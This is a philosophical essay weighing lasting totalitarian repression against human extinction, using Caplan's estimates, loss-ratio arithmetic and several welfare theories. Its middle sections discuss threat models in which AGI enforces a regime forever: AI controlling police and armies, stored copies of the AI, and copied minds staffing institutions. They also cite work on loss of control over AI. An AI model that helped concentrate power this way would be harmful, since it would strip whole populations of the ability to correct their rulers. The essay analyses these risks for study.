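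Greaves also considers the objection that "existential" is a poor word for the broad concept, because many of the catastrophes it covers have nothing obvious to do with whether anything exists. She has some sympathy with this, but says it is at most a reason to rename the concept, not to abandon it. She also offers the reply that the concept does concern the existence of something, namely a flourishing future. That reply is weak, because we could describe almost any loss this way. Poverty would be existential too, since it is the non-existence of wealth. Greaves keeps the word for continuity with earlier discussions.

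This answers the complaint about the word but not the one about hidden values. The better argument for a broad concept is practical, because a government choosing between a policy that risks extinction and one that risks permanent tyranny would need to compare the two outcomes, even if separate fields studied them. The loss ratio gives each outcome its own number, which allows the comparison without requiring anyone to treat them as equally bad.

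Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), writing for Apollo Research, classify losses of control over AI systems by how severe they are and how hard they would be to stop. Their highest category, "strict" loss of control, covers maximally severe and permanent events, and their example is human extinction. They leave out human disempowerment because it is too uncertain. They also use economic damage as a stand-in for severity and persistence, so a society that stayed rich while permanently losing control of its own future might score quite low.

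Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish human extinction, irreversible civilizational collapse and permanent human disempowerment, and they insist that evidence for one is not automatically evidence for the others. Permanently disempowered people could be numerous and prosperous but have no meaningful influence over the direction of civilization and no realistic way to regain it. That could be an existential catastrophe, but not ultimate harm.

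A permanent human dictatorship does not fit neatly into Sienicki and Sienicki's scheme. Everyone is alive and the economy may work well, so it is neither extinction nor collapse. Whether it is disempowerment depends on whether the dictator's influence counts as humanity's. They say that their measure of human agency leaves open how influence is distributed among people, but that distribution is what matters when one person has nearly all the influence.

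## What lasting repression is and when it counts as a catastrophe

Lasting repression is rule that most people cannot end and that denies them basic freedoms for most or all of humanity's remaining future. A dictatorship can be terrible without taking away much of humanity's future.

The economist Bryan Caplan distinguishes totalitarian regimes from milder authoritarian ones in "The totalitarian threat", his chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). Totalitarian regimes try to remake human nature, which takes an all-embracing ideology, a single party, police terror, and control of the media, the army and the economy. Many authoritarian regimes leave their citizens reasonably prosperous. By Caplan's account, China went from totalitarian to authoritarian after Mao Zedong died in 1976, but remained a dictatorship. He also notes that authoritarian government has historically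 been durable, while the main totalitarian regimes did not last. The milder kind of repression, which destroys less value per year, may therefore be more likely to last.

A regime can be extremely severe but rule only a small part of humanity. The Khmer Rouge killed a larger share of its people than any other totalitarian regime, but it ruled only Cambodia. Repression could also cover nearly everyone without a world government. In George Orwell's *1984*, three totalitarian states together control the Earth.

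Writers set very different standards for duration. *Here Are The Pathways*, a post by the founder of Formation Research, uses "lock-in" for harmful features of the world that stay stable for centuries or longer. *Stable totalitarianism*, an overview of the subject, uses the term in its title only for regimes that last many millennia or forever. Three centuries of repression would be appallingly long for the people living through it, but a tiny part of a future that might last a million years.

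### Ord's three kinds of dystopia

In *The Precipice*, Ord uses "unrecoverable dystopia" for a civilization that survives but is stuck in a terrible form, with little or no value. He divides these dystopias into three types by how many of their inhabitants want them: undesired (nobody does), enforced (only some do), and desired (most do).

The clearest cases of lasting repression are enforced dystopias, in which a small group wants the regime and imposes it on everyone else, as the Party does in *1984*.

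Usually no ruler is responsible for an undesired dystopia. If companies and countries had to keep cutting costs to survive, wages and living conditions could fall to a miserable level that all of them would prefer to avoid. People in that world might have very few real choices, but this would count as repression only if somebody was using power to deny them their freedom.

Desired dystopias are harder to classify. Suppose the whole world adopts a religion that stops its followers from noticing some grave injustice. If they could still change their minds and vote for something else, nobody is repressing them, even if they never do. If the authorities would crush any attempt to change the system, or have made people incapable of wanting to change it, it is repression with popular support.

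William MacAskill expects support of this kind to be normal in a future dictatorship. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), he argues that a dictator with sufficiently advanced technology could design people, or AI systems that count as people, to endorse the regime. The regime would then not need surveillance or terror, because its rulers would know that nobody would rebel. By Caplan's standard, such a regime might be less brutal than any in the twentieth century, but its subjects would have even less chance of ending it.

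### What ended past regimes

Hitler's Thousand-Year Reich lasted less than thirteen years, and only military defeat ended it. Caplan thinks Hitler would have remained dictator for life if he had been less aggressive abroad, since he faced no serious opposition at home and his generals wanted him to be more cautious. Stalin and Mao were less expansionist, and both ruled until they died.

Stalin's and Mao's regimes softened when new leaders took over. Nikita Khrushchev killed far fewer people than Stalin had and released most of the slave labourers. Deng Xiaoping returned Chinese farming to private hands in all but name. By 1985 the Soviet leadership was running out of reliable veterans of the Stalin years, and it appointed the 54-year-old Mikhail Gorbachev. His moderate reforms led to larger changes, and the Soviet Union broke up in 1991. Caplan thinks the party could have avoided this by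 considering only hard-liners for the leadership.

Caplan rejects the common view that these systems changed because they did not work. Communist rule was very secure while Stalin and Mao were starving millions of people, and the reforms came when conditions were comparatively good. This shows that a totalitarian regime can survive terrible failures for decades. But failure still did the regimes some harm on Caplan's account, since officials lost faith in their own system when they saw how much richer and happier people were in freer countries.

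A regime could protect its future leaders from this comparison by isolating the country, as North Korea has done. But it would learn nothing from the rest of the world and fall behind, until its neighbours could remove it at little risk. Caplan concludes that totalitarian regimes have had to choose between exposing their elites to freer countries and becoming too weak to survive.

The evidence for this is limited. Only a few totalitarian regimes have existed, and Caplan says the collapse of the Soviet bloc was so interconnected that it basically counts as one observation.

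### What could make a regime last

Caplan doubts the common assumption that better surveillance would make a dictatorship permanent. After Stalin, the Soviet authorities could already control ordinary people through fear by jailing a few thousand dissidents a year. The threat to the system came from secret sceptics inside the party, and cameras do little to expose them. Brain scans that revealed what officials really thought might expose them. A regime could also use genetic tests to keep independent-minded people out of the party, or breed a more obedient population.

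Life extension would deal with succession more directly. Caplan thinks Stalin and Mao would probably still be in power today if medicine could have kept them in peak condition.

A totalitarian world government would face no outside threats. No foreign army could invade, and its officials would have no freer country to envy. The regime could also stagnate without falling behind anyone. Stagnation might help it, since "avoid all change" is an easier rule to follow than "avoid all dangerous change". A few totalitarian states sharing the world would have some of the same advantages, but one of them might liberalise and make the others look bad.

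Caplan estimates the probability that a totalitarian world government will emerge within a thousand years and last for at least a thousand years.

| Assumption | Caplan's probability |
|---|---|
| None | 5% |
| Cheap, accurate genetic screening for personality, and parents free to decide how to use it | 3% |
| The same screening, with extensive government regulation | 10% |
| The number of independent countries does not fall in the next thousand years | 0.1% |
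| The number of countries falls to one | 25% |

He admits these figures involve a lot of guesswork. They imply that political unification matters far more than genetics, since the last two rows differ by a factor of 250.

These estimates also fit badly with Caplan's claim in the same chapter that world government seems likely to emerge gradually over a few centuries. If a single world state has a 25 percent chance of leading to lasting totalitarianism, an overall estimate of 5 percent implies at most a 20 percent chance of a single world state. If "likely" means 60 percent, the overall figure should be at least 15 percent. Caplan could reply that a world government might leave countries nominally independent, so that their number never falls to one.

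### Lock-in through advanced AI

Caplan wrote before anyone had worked out in detail how AI could keep a regime in power. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman later did this in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly any intellectual work people can.

MacAskill summarises their argument by imagining a state that dominates the world and wants to keep its constitution forever. The state trains an AGI to enforce that constitution and gives it control of the police and the army, or builds robot police and soldiers that will obey the constitution. It stores copies of the AGI in many places so that no accident can destroy them all. If later versions start to interpret the constitution differently as they learn, the state can reload the original and ask it. MacAskill compares this to consulting the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander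 Hamilton about the US Constitution.

This would solve the succession problem without life extension, because the enforcer would never die. It could also solve the problem of secret sceptics. MacAskill imagines Stalin copying his own mind, or training an AGI to imitate it closely, and filling the Politburo, the police and the army with the copies.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman call a feature of the world locked in at a given time if people could not have predicted its long-run form before then, but afterwards only a much smaller range of outcomes has any real chance. Lock-in does not require a permanent regime, since a world that was bound to alternate between dictatorship and revolution would also be locked in.

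A regime would still have to dominate the world first. In a note to his chapter, Caplan says Bostrom suggested to him that a country could use a breakthrough in AI or nanotechnology to subjugate everyone else. Caplan replied that modern communications would spread the breakthrough too quickly. MacAskill is closer to Bostrom, and thinks AI could speed up its own development so much that even a small lead would soon become decisive. If he is right, leaking the technology would not help much, because by the time others had copied it the leader would have something far better. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, describes a route that does not need conquest, in which AGI concentrates the global economy so radically that democratic institutions break. He presents this as a tail risk.

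MacAskill also argues that a regime would not need permanent control at the start. Rulers who were secure for 10 years could use that time to become secure for another 20, then for another 40, and so on. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity".

The idea depends on whether each longer period is as easy to survive as the shorter one before it. Suppose a regime has a 90 percent chance of surviving each period. If the periods keep doubling, it needs to survive 17 of them to last a million years, and the chance is 0.9<sup>17</sup>, or about 17 percent. If every period is a decade, it needs to survive 100 of them to last a thousand years, and the chance is about 1 in 38,000. The history Caplan describes looks more like the second calculation, since the Soviet leadership became less secure as its veterans aged, but MacAskill's case depends on technologies that no regime has yet had.

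### Whether regimes would decay, split or reform

80,000 Hours' *Why Orwell would hate AI* (2024) notes that even the most successful totalitarian regimes have rarely lasted more than a few decades. Holden Karnofsky thinks this could be the most important century in history, partly because of lock-in. In *Weak point in "most important century"*, he calls lock-in a weak point of his argument, describes his discussion of it as hand-wavy, and says that no in-depth technical report backs it up. *AGI and Lock-in* partly fills that gap by showing how a regime could last, but it doesn't show that one would.

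The best recent objections come from political scientists who study how governments use AI. Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, point out that any system for predicting who will rebel makes mistakes, and that rebels are rare. If ten people in a million are rebels and the system is 99 percent accurate, it will catch nearly all ten but also flag about 10,000 innocent people. Making it less sensitive would flag fewer innocent people but miss more rebels.

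In 2022, officials in Henan, China, reportedly turned people's Covid health codes red to stop them travelling to protest about frozen bank deposits. Anger at arbitrary restrictions like this grew until protests broke out in several cities that November, and the government abruptly dropped most of its Covid rules. In Iran, AI cameras did not stop women from defying the dress code or prevent the huge uprising of January 2026.

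Anastasopoulos and Lian think better AI cannot solve the problem, but their arithmetic depends on the error rate. A system that flagged one innocent person in a million would produce about one false alarm in the same population. Their other arguments are harder to answer. People change their behaviour once they know what the system looks for, and local officials distort the data to please their superiors.

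Fear also distorts the data that AI learns from. Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023) presents research on a "Digital Dictator's Dilemma", which found that AI censors less accurately where there has been more censorship and repression, because frightened people stop writing what they think. Its accuracy falls most in a crisis, when they suddenly start saying it.

These studies show that AI does not let a government see everything, but a regime can survive without that ability. Stalin's government punished enormous numbers of innocent people and was still very secure. The Iranian government survived the 2026 uprising through extreme violence that may have killed more than thirty thousand people. A regime's survival depends more on whether its forces will keep obeying orders to shoot than on how much it can see.

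Lian (2026), in *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem*, argues that they may not, because however much a regime can see, it still relies on people who can shirk, defect or disobey. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, fears that this will change. In an essay that Truex quotes in *Will AI Create Permanent Dictatorships?*, Amodei writes that human enforcers limit how cruel current autocracies can be, and that powerful enough AI would remove this limit. Both can be right, since Lian is describing present regimes and Amodei a possible future one. But a present regime would have to survive its dependence on human enforcers until it could replace them, and they would have good reason to object.

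Technology might also help the opposition. Molly Roberts, a scholar of Chinese censorship whom Truex interviewed, expects each side to keep adapting to the other, as happened with social media, which people used both to organise and to repress. *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence* (Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues, 2026) likewise rejects the assumption that AI simply favours autocracies. This is a good reason to doubt that AI will entrench existing dictatorships, but a weaker one once one side controls the army, the factories and the design of the next generation of AI.

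A regime that could not be overthrown might still split. MacAskill thinks star systems may be much easier to defend than to attack. If so, a local tyrant could hold one indefinitely, but a central government would also find it very hard to recapture a colony that broke away. Space settlement could therefore make repression last longer while reducing the share of humanity that lives under it.

Rulers might also reform the regime themselves. MacAskill allows that a world dictator could give up power or adopt better values. A ruler who lived for ten thousand years would have a long time to change their mind, but one who feared doing so might be able to alter their own brain to prevent it. We have no idea how many rulers would choose that, since none has ever had the option.

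*Beyond Existential Risk* considers lock-in this century at least as likely as extinction, but that includes lock-in of good institutions and of ones only slightly worse than they could have been. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* says it would be hard for a repressive regime to dominate much of the world and then eliminate all competition, resistance and change. Caplan's 5 percent estimate is for regimes that last a thousand years, a very small part of the future that humanity might have, so it is less alarming than it sounds.

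### The arithmetic of duration

The philosopher Michael Huemer (2020) supposes that humanity lasts another million years, with an average population of eight billion and an average life of 80 years, which gives 100 trillion lives. We can also assume that everyone would have the same welfare in a free world, that welfare adds up across lives, and that extinction is worth 0.

Suppose a world tyranny begins immediately, lasts a thousand years and leaves every life exactly at the neutral level. It removes all the welfare from those thousand years but leaves the other 999,000 years unchanged, so the future loses 0.1 percent of its value. To remove 90 percent, the same tyranny would have to last 900,000 years.

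More generally, the loss ratio is

severity × extent × duration

Severity here is the share of welfare an average person loses under the regime. It is 0.5 if life is half as good as in a free world, 1 if life is at the neutral level, and more than 1 if life is below that level. Extent is the share of humanity that lives under the regime, and duration is the share of the remaining future that the regime lasts.

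| Regime | Severity | Extent | Duration | Loss ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World tyranny for 1,000 years, lives at the neutral level | 1 | 1 | 0.001 | 0.1% |
| The same for 900,000 years | 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 90% |
| Permanent tyranny over half of humanity | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 50% |
| Permanent mild dictatorship, lives 60 percent as good as free ones | 0.4 | 1 | 1 | 40% |
| World tyranny for 450,000 years, lives as bad as free lives are good | 2 | 1 | 0.45 | 90% |

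A regime that makes lives worse than nothing can do the same damage in less time, but it cannot easily do so in a thousand years. For a thousand-year regime to remove 90 percent of the value of a million-year future, each year under it would have to be 899 times as bad as a free year is good. We would need a theory of value to judge whether suffering could be that intense, and whether a permanent regime of this kind would be worse than extinction.

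A short tyranny can do far more damage through what it leaves behind than while it lasts. Suppose a regime falls after a thousand years and leaves humanity with a 30 percent chance of going extinct at that point. The expected loss is then about 30 percent of the future's value, nearly all of it from the risk of extinction. Caplan notes that people in totalitarian states are afraid to report bad news, and that Stalin ignored overwhelming evidence that Hitler was about to invade. A world government that punished people for warning it about a new disease could fail in the same way. Caplan adds that such regimes can be very effective against dangers they take seriously, so they could either raise or lower the risk of extinction. A fallen regime might also leave behind an ideology that made life worse for the rest of history.

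The calculation also depends on how long humanity would otherwise survive. If we faced a 1 in 1,000 risk of extinction every year, our expected future would be only about a thousand years long. A thousand-year tyranny beginning now would then take up about 63 percent of that future's expected value, enough to count as an existential catastrophe if the threshold is 50 percent. But if humanity would later spread to other planets and grow enormously, the first thousand years would account for less than 0.1 percent of the expected value, as long as the tyranny did not prevent or delay the expansion.

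### Which regimes are existential catastrophes

With a threshold of 90 percent, a regime that leaves lives at the neutral level is an existential catastrophe only if it rules nearly everyone for nearly all of the remaining future. With a threshold of 50 percent, such a regime also counts if it rules nearly everyone for slightly more than half of that time. The permanent mild dictatorship in the table meets neither threshold, although it removes 400 times as much value as a thousand years of much harsher rule.

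Totalitarian rule in Nazi Germany, the Soviet Union and Maoist China was terrible but temporary, unless it had lasting effects that we cannot yet see. By Caplan's figures, these regimes killed more than 100 million civilians. North Korea's regime is still in power, but it rules well under 1 percent of humanity, so it could last forever and still fall far short of either threshold. A thousand-year world tyranny would also be terrible but temporary if humanity fully recovered afterwards, even if about 100 billion people had lived and died under it. A loss can be larger than every atrocity in history combined and still be a very small fraction of the future.

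Suppose a new world dictatorship has a 5 percent chance of lasting for the whole million years and will otherwise fall within a century. If lives under it are at the neutral level, the takeover removes about 5 percent of the expected value of the future. That is too little to be an existential catastrophe by either threshold, but it is 50 times the loss from a tyranny certain to last exactly a thousand years. For most dictatorships that gained control of the world, the small chance of permanence would account for the largest part of the expected loss.

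## Ranking extinction and repression by total welfare

On the total view, which ranks futures by the sum of everyone's welfare, a permanent dictatorship can be better or worse than extinction. Suppose immediate painless extinction is worth 0 and the future we can now expect is worth 100. A mild but permanent dictatorship worth 5 would remove 95 units, so its loss ratio is 0.95. It is an existential catastrophe even if the threshold is a 90 percent loss, but extinction would be slightly worse. A harsh permanent dictatorship worth minus 20 would remove 120 units, for a loss ratio of 1.2, and extinction would be better.

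We can interpret these numbers using the method in Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia*, which compares futures with gambles that risk extinction. One future is more than twice as good as another if a 50 percent chance of the first and a 50 percent chance of extinction is better than a guarantee of the second. So if a mild dictatorship is worth 5, living under it forever is exactly as good as a 5 percent chance of the future we now expect and a 95 percent chance that everyone dies. Anyone who prefers the dictatorship to that gamble values it at more than 5.

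A society can score 5 even if its people live well, because the total view counts the number of good lives as well as their quality. Forethought calculates that if humanity could reach 20 billion galaxies, an ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve one 20 billionth of what was possible. A comfortable dictatorship could score close to 0 just by keeping everyone on Earth, if people would otherwise have had a good chance of settling other galaxies.

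### Why the sign of the total matters

The total view favours a regime spreading to a thousand planets if the average life under it is even slightly worth living. If the average life is slightly below the neutral level, spreading makes the total a thousand times worse, because adding more lives like the existing ones increases the size of a total without changing its sign. Rozendal (2019), in *Uncertainty about the expected moral value of the long-term future*, notes that a totalitarian regime with ambitions in space could do far worse than curtail humanity's potential.

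Total welfare can also be negative when most people have lives worth living, or positive when most do not. Suppose 95 percent of people under a regime have lives at a welfare level of 1, and the other 5 percent live in labour camps at minus 30. The average is 0.95 − 1.5, or minus 0.55, so extinction would be better even though nearly everyone has a life worth living. Now suppose 90 percent live at minus 1 and a ruling class of 10 percent lives at 20. The average is 1.1, so the regime is better than extinction, although nine people in ten would have been better off never existing. Many people would reject the second verdict, and perhaps the first, but both follow from adding up welfare without regard to who has it.

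### Disputes over the neutral level

Two people can agree about every detail of life under a regime and still disagree about whether it is worse than extinction, because they set the neutral level differently. Suppose the average life rates 7 out of 10 in a free world and 4 under the regime, and that both would have the same number of people. If the neutral level is 3.85, a free life is worth 3.15 and a life under the regime is worth 0.15, about 5 percent as much. If the neutral level is 4.5, a free life is worth 2.5 and a life under the regime is worth minus 0.5, which is minus 20 percent of the value of a free life. So the mild dictatorship worth 5 and the harsh one worth minus 20 could be the same regime, evaluated with different neutral levels.

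The evidence about where the neutral level lies is weak. In *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, Brauner and Grosse-Holz conclude that the average human life today is probably worth living, because most people say they are content, most report more positive than negative emotions, and few die by suicide (1.7 percent of deaths in the United States). But they accept that people can think a life is worth living even when its welfare is negative, and that the intense suffering of the worst-off could outweigh the milder happiness of everyone else.

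Vinding (2022), in *Critique of MacAskill's "Is It Good to Make Happy People?"*, adds that someone can be very satisfied with life now and still think the good in it does not make up for past suffering. All of this evidence would be even less reliable under a dictatorship, where people may be afraid to answer honestly.

Surveys about whole populations don't settle the matter either. Vinding reports a study in which people thought, on average, that a population needs at least three happy people for every unhappy one to be better than no population at all. By that standard, a regime under which 70 percent of people were happy and 30 percent equally unhappy would be worse than no population, whereas on the total view it is clearly better. The median answer rose to 100 to 1 in a pilot study that asked about pushing a button to create a new world. One of the researchers told Vinding that framing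 affects answers so much that nobody should draw strong conclusions from a single study of this kind.

### Adding animals

The figures so far count only people's welfare. Suppose farmed animals would suffer in any future with humans in it, and that their suffering is worth minus 30. The value of the expected future falls from 100 to 70, the mild dictatorship from 5 to minus 25, and the harsh one from minus 20 to minus 50. Extinction stays at 0, because without people there would be no farms. The mild dictatorship is now worse than extinction, with a loss ratio of 95/70, or about 1.36, even though it treats animals no worse than a free society would.

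If the mild dictatorship abolished animal farming, its total welfare would return to 5 and it would again be better than extinction. Abolishing farming would not make the harsh dictatorship better than extinction, because extinction would end farming too. For that, the harsh dictatorship would have to leave wild animals better off than they would be in a world without people.

Brauner and Grosse-Holz think it very unclear whether the average wild animal has a life worth living, since most small animals die young and painfully. If such lives are bad on balance, a repressive regime that destroyed their habitats could in principle rank above extinction on the total view, however miserable its human subjects were.

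The result depends heavily on how much small animals count. Brauner and Grosse-Holz modelled a future in which a civilization like ours spreads through space and takes animals with it. The expected value of that future was positive when they weighted each creature by its number of neurons, and negative when they used the square root of that number. A human has about 86 billion neurons and a honeybee about a million, so one person counts as much as 86,000 bees by the first method but fewer than 300 by the second. They estimate that there are at least 100 million insects and spiders for every person. They stress that changing other uncertain assumptions could also reverse the result.

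If humans went extinct, another species might evolve and build a civilization. If that future were worth 10 units more than an Earth with no civilization, a permanent human dictatorship worth only 5 units more would be worse than extinction. Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect other civilizations to share fewer of our values than our own descendants would. If they are right, the case for survival is stronger, but we don't know how another civilization's values would compare with a dictator's.

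### The break-even chance of escape

If people might overthrow a regime, its expected value is higher than its value if it lasts forever. Let p be the probability that they overthrow the harsh dictatorship, and suppose that doing so soon would restore a future worth 100. The expected value after the takeover is 100p − 20(1 − p). The takeover is exactly as bad as extinction when this equals 0:

100p − 20(1 − p) = 0

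120p = 20

p = 1/6

The takeover is less bad than extinction if the chance of overthrow is above one in six, and worse if the chance is lower. More generally, if a lasting regime is worth minus h, the break-even chance is h / (100 + h).

| Value of the regime if it lasts | Break-even chance of overthrow |
|---|---|
| −5 | 4.8% |
| −20 | 16.7% |
| −50 | 33.3% |
| −100 | 50% |
| −300 | 75% |

The takeover does not become acceptable at the break-even chance of overthrow, one in six, because its loss ratio is then 1, the same as extinction's. The loss ratio falls to 0.9 when the chance of overthrow is 25 percent, and to 0.5 when it is about 58 percent.

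Given how Forethought defines amounts of value, the one-in-six threshold is equivalent to valuing the regime at minus 20. People who find it hard to put a number on life under a tyranny can therefore work backwards, by asking how likely escape would have to be before they would choose survival over a painless end for everyone. If they would need an even chance, they think the tyranny is as bad as the expected future is good.

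The calculation assumes that freedom comes early and that recovery is complete. If the harsh regime ruled for half of humanity's remaining time before it fell, the future would be worth 0.5 × (−20) + 0.5 × 100, or 40, and the break-even chance would rise to one in three. If it ruled for five sixths of that time, the total would be 0 even if liberation were certain. The break-even chance would also be one in three if freedom came early but the ruined society could recover only 40 of the original 100.

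The ranking depends on the chance that people ever escape, which can be much larger than the chance in any one century. With a steady 0.1 percent chance per century, the cumulative chance passes one in six after about 18,000 years, a short delay in a future of a million years. But a regime might become more secure with time. If the chance were 5 percent in the first century and halved in each century after that, the cumulative chance would never reach 10 percent. Extinction would then be better than the harsh regime, even though the regime would look much easier to overthrow at the start than one with a steady 0.1 percent chance.

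### Whether survival keeps options open

A common argument for survival is that it lets us change our minds. In a 2014 passage that Rozendal quotes, MacAskill argued that if we continue to exist, we can always let ourselves go extinct later or, more realistically, greatly reduce our numbers. On this argument, even someone who suspects that the future will be bad has a reason to wait and learn more, because extinction is irreversible.

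The break-even calculation already includes part of this option value, because it counts the chance of overthrow, which extinction would remove. Counting that chance again would overstate the value of survival. The option value argument adds something only if people who failed to overthrow the regime could still end its misery, for instance by agreeing to have no more children.

Suppose the harsh regime has a 10 percent chance of being overthrown. Its expected value is 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × (−20), or minus 8, which is worse than extinction. If people could always stop as soon as they learned that escape was impossible, the minus 20 would become roughly 0 and the expected value would rise by 18 units to 10, reversing the ranking. If they could stop only some of the time, they would have to do so in at least four ninths of the cases where the regime was not overthrown for the regime to be no worse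 than extinction.

People living under lasting repression probably could not choose extinction later, because a regime that can defeat every revolt can probably also force them to have children, or manufacture new subjects. Rozendal argues that a bad future contains option value only if people are both able and motivated to change course, and that such people would rarely end up in one. *The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed* makes the same point about dystopias in general, where people are unlikely to be able to reflect carefully and coordinate.

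The rulers could change course, but they might not want to, because their own lives may be excellent. *Beyond Existential Risk* suggests that a permanent dictator could learn what is morally valuable and not care, or choose never to learn it so as to avoid a change of heart.

Brauner and Grosse-Holz estimated the value of letting our descendants make a related decision, whether to settle space. In their model, this option was worth 0.07 when the 90 percent confidence interval for the value of the future ran from minus 0.9 to 0.9. They call this value fairly moderate because most of the expected harm comes from futures controlled by indifferent or malicious agents, who would not use the option to limit the harm.

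Survival also means the future could get worse. Suppose a crueller ruler might one day take over the mild dictatorship worth 5 and reduce its value to minus 50. If the chance of this were more than one in eleven, the regime's expected value would be negative, making it worse than extinction. Resistance is risky too. If a failed revolt led to reprisals that lowered the harsh regime's value from minus 20 to minus 40, a revolt would need about a 29 percent chance of success for the future to be as good as extinction.

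The option-value argument is much stronger before a takeover, while people are still free to prevent one. Even Lukas Gloor, a critic quoted in *The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed*, thinks option value makes preventing extinction quite a bit more important, partly because our descendants will know more than we do. The essay recommends putting some effort into making the future better if we survive, but does not recommend making extinction more likely.

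### Whether good futures are likelier than bad ones

How bad a lasting regime would be depends partly on why people do harm. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill argues that people sometimes produce good things for their own sake but rarely do the same with bad things. Even the worst atrocities have usually been a means to another end or a side effect of pursuing one. Sadists, too, may act partly to keep power or show their status.

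MacAskill gave a simpler version of the argument in a 2022 interview with 80,000 Hours. He thinks humanity could lose almost all of its potential in many ways, and that most of the resulting futures have a value close to zero, perhaps slightly positive or slightly negative. Some futures are extremely good because people are trying to do what is best. He finds it much harder to see how things could go as badly as possible, since hardly anyone in history has been what he calls an "effective anti-altruist", someone who tries to cause as much suffering as they can.

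He concedes that the worst possible world is much worse than the best possible world is good, because the worst experiences are more intense than the best. But he thinks the best futures are so much more likely that we have some reason to expect the future to be good overall.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose an almost perfect future is worth 1,000 and has an 11 percent chance, while an almost maximally terrible one is worth minus 10,000 and has a 0.1 percent chance. If all other futures average 0, the expected value is 110 − 10, or 100. The terrible future is ten times as bad as the almost perfect one is good, but it is so unlikely that it lowers the expected value by only 10.

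Persson and Savulescu accept MacAskill's claim about motives and, at least for the sake of argument, that the best futures are more likely than the worst. They reply that this doesn't tell us much about the expected value, because a moderately bad future could still be the most likely. In the example, the other futures have a combined probability of 88.9 percent. If their average value were below about minus 112, the expected value would be negative, even though on average they would be only about a ninth as bad as the perfect future is good. MacAskill's conclusion therefore depends on the ordinary futures in between being close to neutral, and the rarity of sadists is not enough to show that.

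Persson and Savulescu think those futures could easily be bad, because people will often harm strangers for a smaller benefit to their own side, and because harming is so much easier than benefiting that mistakes will usually make things worse. MacAskill finds it hard to explain how enormous numbers of people could end up living in misery across the cosmos if nobody wanted it. Persson and Savulescu answer that side effects and misjudgments could lead to such a future, while a paradise could not come about so easily.

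Brauner and Grosse-Holz think future agents are more likely to be indifferent to what we value than to want the opposite, but that such indifference could still cause terrible suffering. They observe that people developed factory farming because they wanted meat, not because they wanted animals to suffer. A regime that treated its subjects only as a source of labour could likewise make their lives miserable even if that was nobody's goal.

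But an accident can explain how misery begins more easily than why it lasts. In a free society, people who are suffering will try to fix what went wrong, and others will sometimes help them. Over a million years, even very bad mistakes might then take up only a small part of history. Under lasting repression, the victims cannot fix what went wrong, and the rulers may not notice or care. Persson and Savulescu's argument is therefore especially strong for repression. They also suggest that repression could begin in a society that tolerates intolerant groups, because it may end up in violent conflicts that those groups win, and totalitarian regimes could then lock in their values.

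MacAskill's reasons for hope are weaker in that case. In the interview with 80,000 Hours, he imagines a future in which selfish people want monuments in their honour and altruists want the builders to be happy. With advanced technology, making the builders happy might take so few resources that the two groups could easily reach a deal. But he is describing a fairly liberal world where many people have substantial power. Under a permanent dictatorship, the ruler may be able to take anything the altruists could offer in a deal.

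His point about motives is still some reason to doubt that a secure dictatorship would be extremely cruel. If rulers use terror mainly to stay in power, they need it less once nobody can remove them. They might then be fairly benign, or just stop paying attention to their subjects' welfare. We can't infer which is more likely from the motives of past dictators, because they always had rivals to fear.

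On the total view, Persson and Savulescu are right that a painless end to human life would be better than any future whose total welfare is negative. They add that counting animals would probably strengthen this judgment. But this comparison applies only when the future is known. If a hellish future would be worth minus 50 and the alternative 100, a painless end would be better in expectation only if the hellish future were more than two thirds likely.

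## How the ranking changes under other moral theories

On the total view, extinction is worse than a mild permanent dictatorship but better than a harsh one. The first result depends on counting the absence of each possible good life as a loss. Many philosophers deny that it is a loss, and others think it matters less than suffering, injustice or the end of human achievement.

### Dying out and being gone

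The philosopher Émile Torres separates two things that could be bad about extinction: the process of going extinct, which may involve terror, pain and early death, and the state of being extinct, in which nobody is left. Someone could dread the process but not mind the state, just as some people fear dying but not being dead.

Torres sorts views about extinction into three groups. On equivalence views, extinction is exactly as bad as the process of going extinct, so if everyone freely decided not to have children and nobody suffered as a result, nothing bad would have happened. On further-loss views, being extinct is also bad, because the world then lacks happiness, knowledge or art that it could have had. Parfit held such a view. On pro-extinctionist views, being extinct is better than carrying on, although nearly everyone who holds such a view condemns killing people to bring extinction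 about.

Torres writes about extinction, but the division also matters for repression. All the harm repression does falls on people who live through it. An equivalence theorist can therefore think lasting repression far worse than even a violent extinction. Such an extinction would kill eight billion people, but if 100 trillion people were yet to be born and a regime sent one in ten of them to labour camps, it would imprison ten trillion.

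A further-loss theorist has to decide which loss matters. Extinction would end both happiness and science, while a regime that kept people happy but banned science would end only science. Pro-extinctionists prefer extinction even to a free future, so they will normally prefer it to a repressed one. But those who want humans gone for the sake of nature might rank a dictatorship that confined everyone to a few cities above a free industrial society.

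### Theories about welfare

We can compare the theories by assigning values to lives in three futures with the same number of people. In the free future, the average life is worth 100. Under the mild regime, nine people in ten have lives worth 10 and the tenth has a life worth minus 40, so the average is 5. Under the harsh regime, one person in ten belongs to a ruling class and has a life worth 70, while the others have lives worth minus 30, so the average is minus 20.

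| What counts | Mild regime compared with extinction | Harsh regime compared with extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Total welfare | Better | Worse |
| Only people alive now, if extinction kills them painlessly | Better | Worse |
| Only people alive now, if they simply stop having children | Worse | Worse |
| New miserable lives are bad, new happy lives are neutral | No ranking | Worse |
| Total welfare above a critical level of 10 | Worse | Worse |
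| Only human suffering | Worse | Worse |
| Total welfare, with lives below zero counting three times | Worse | Worse |
| Average welfare, if past lives averaged 20 | Worse | Worse |
| Average welfare, if past lives averaged minus 30 | Better | Better |

On a strict person-affecting view, one outcome can be worse than another only if it is worse for somebody. Da Silva (2015), in *Offsetting the Harms of Extinction*, points out that on this view extinction harms only those alive at the time. Suppose the rest of their lives would be worth 50 each in freedom, 3 under the mild regime and minus 10 under the harsh one. If they died painlessly, the value would be 0, so extinction ranks between the two regimes, as it does on the total view.

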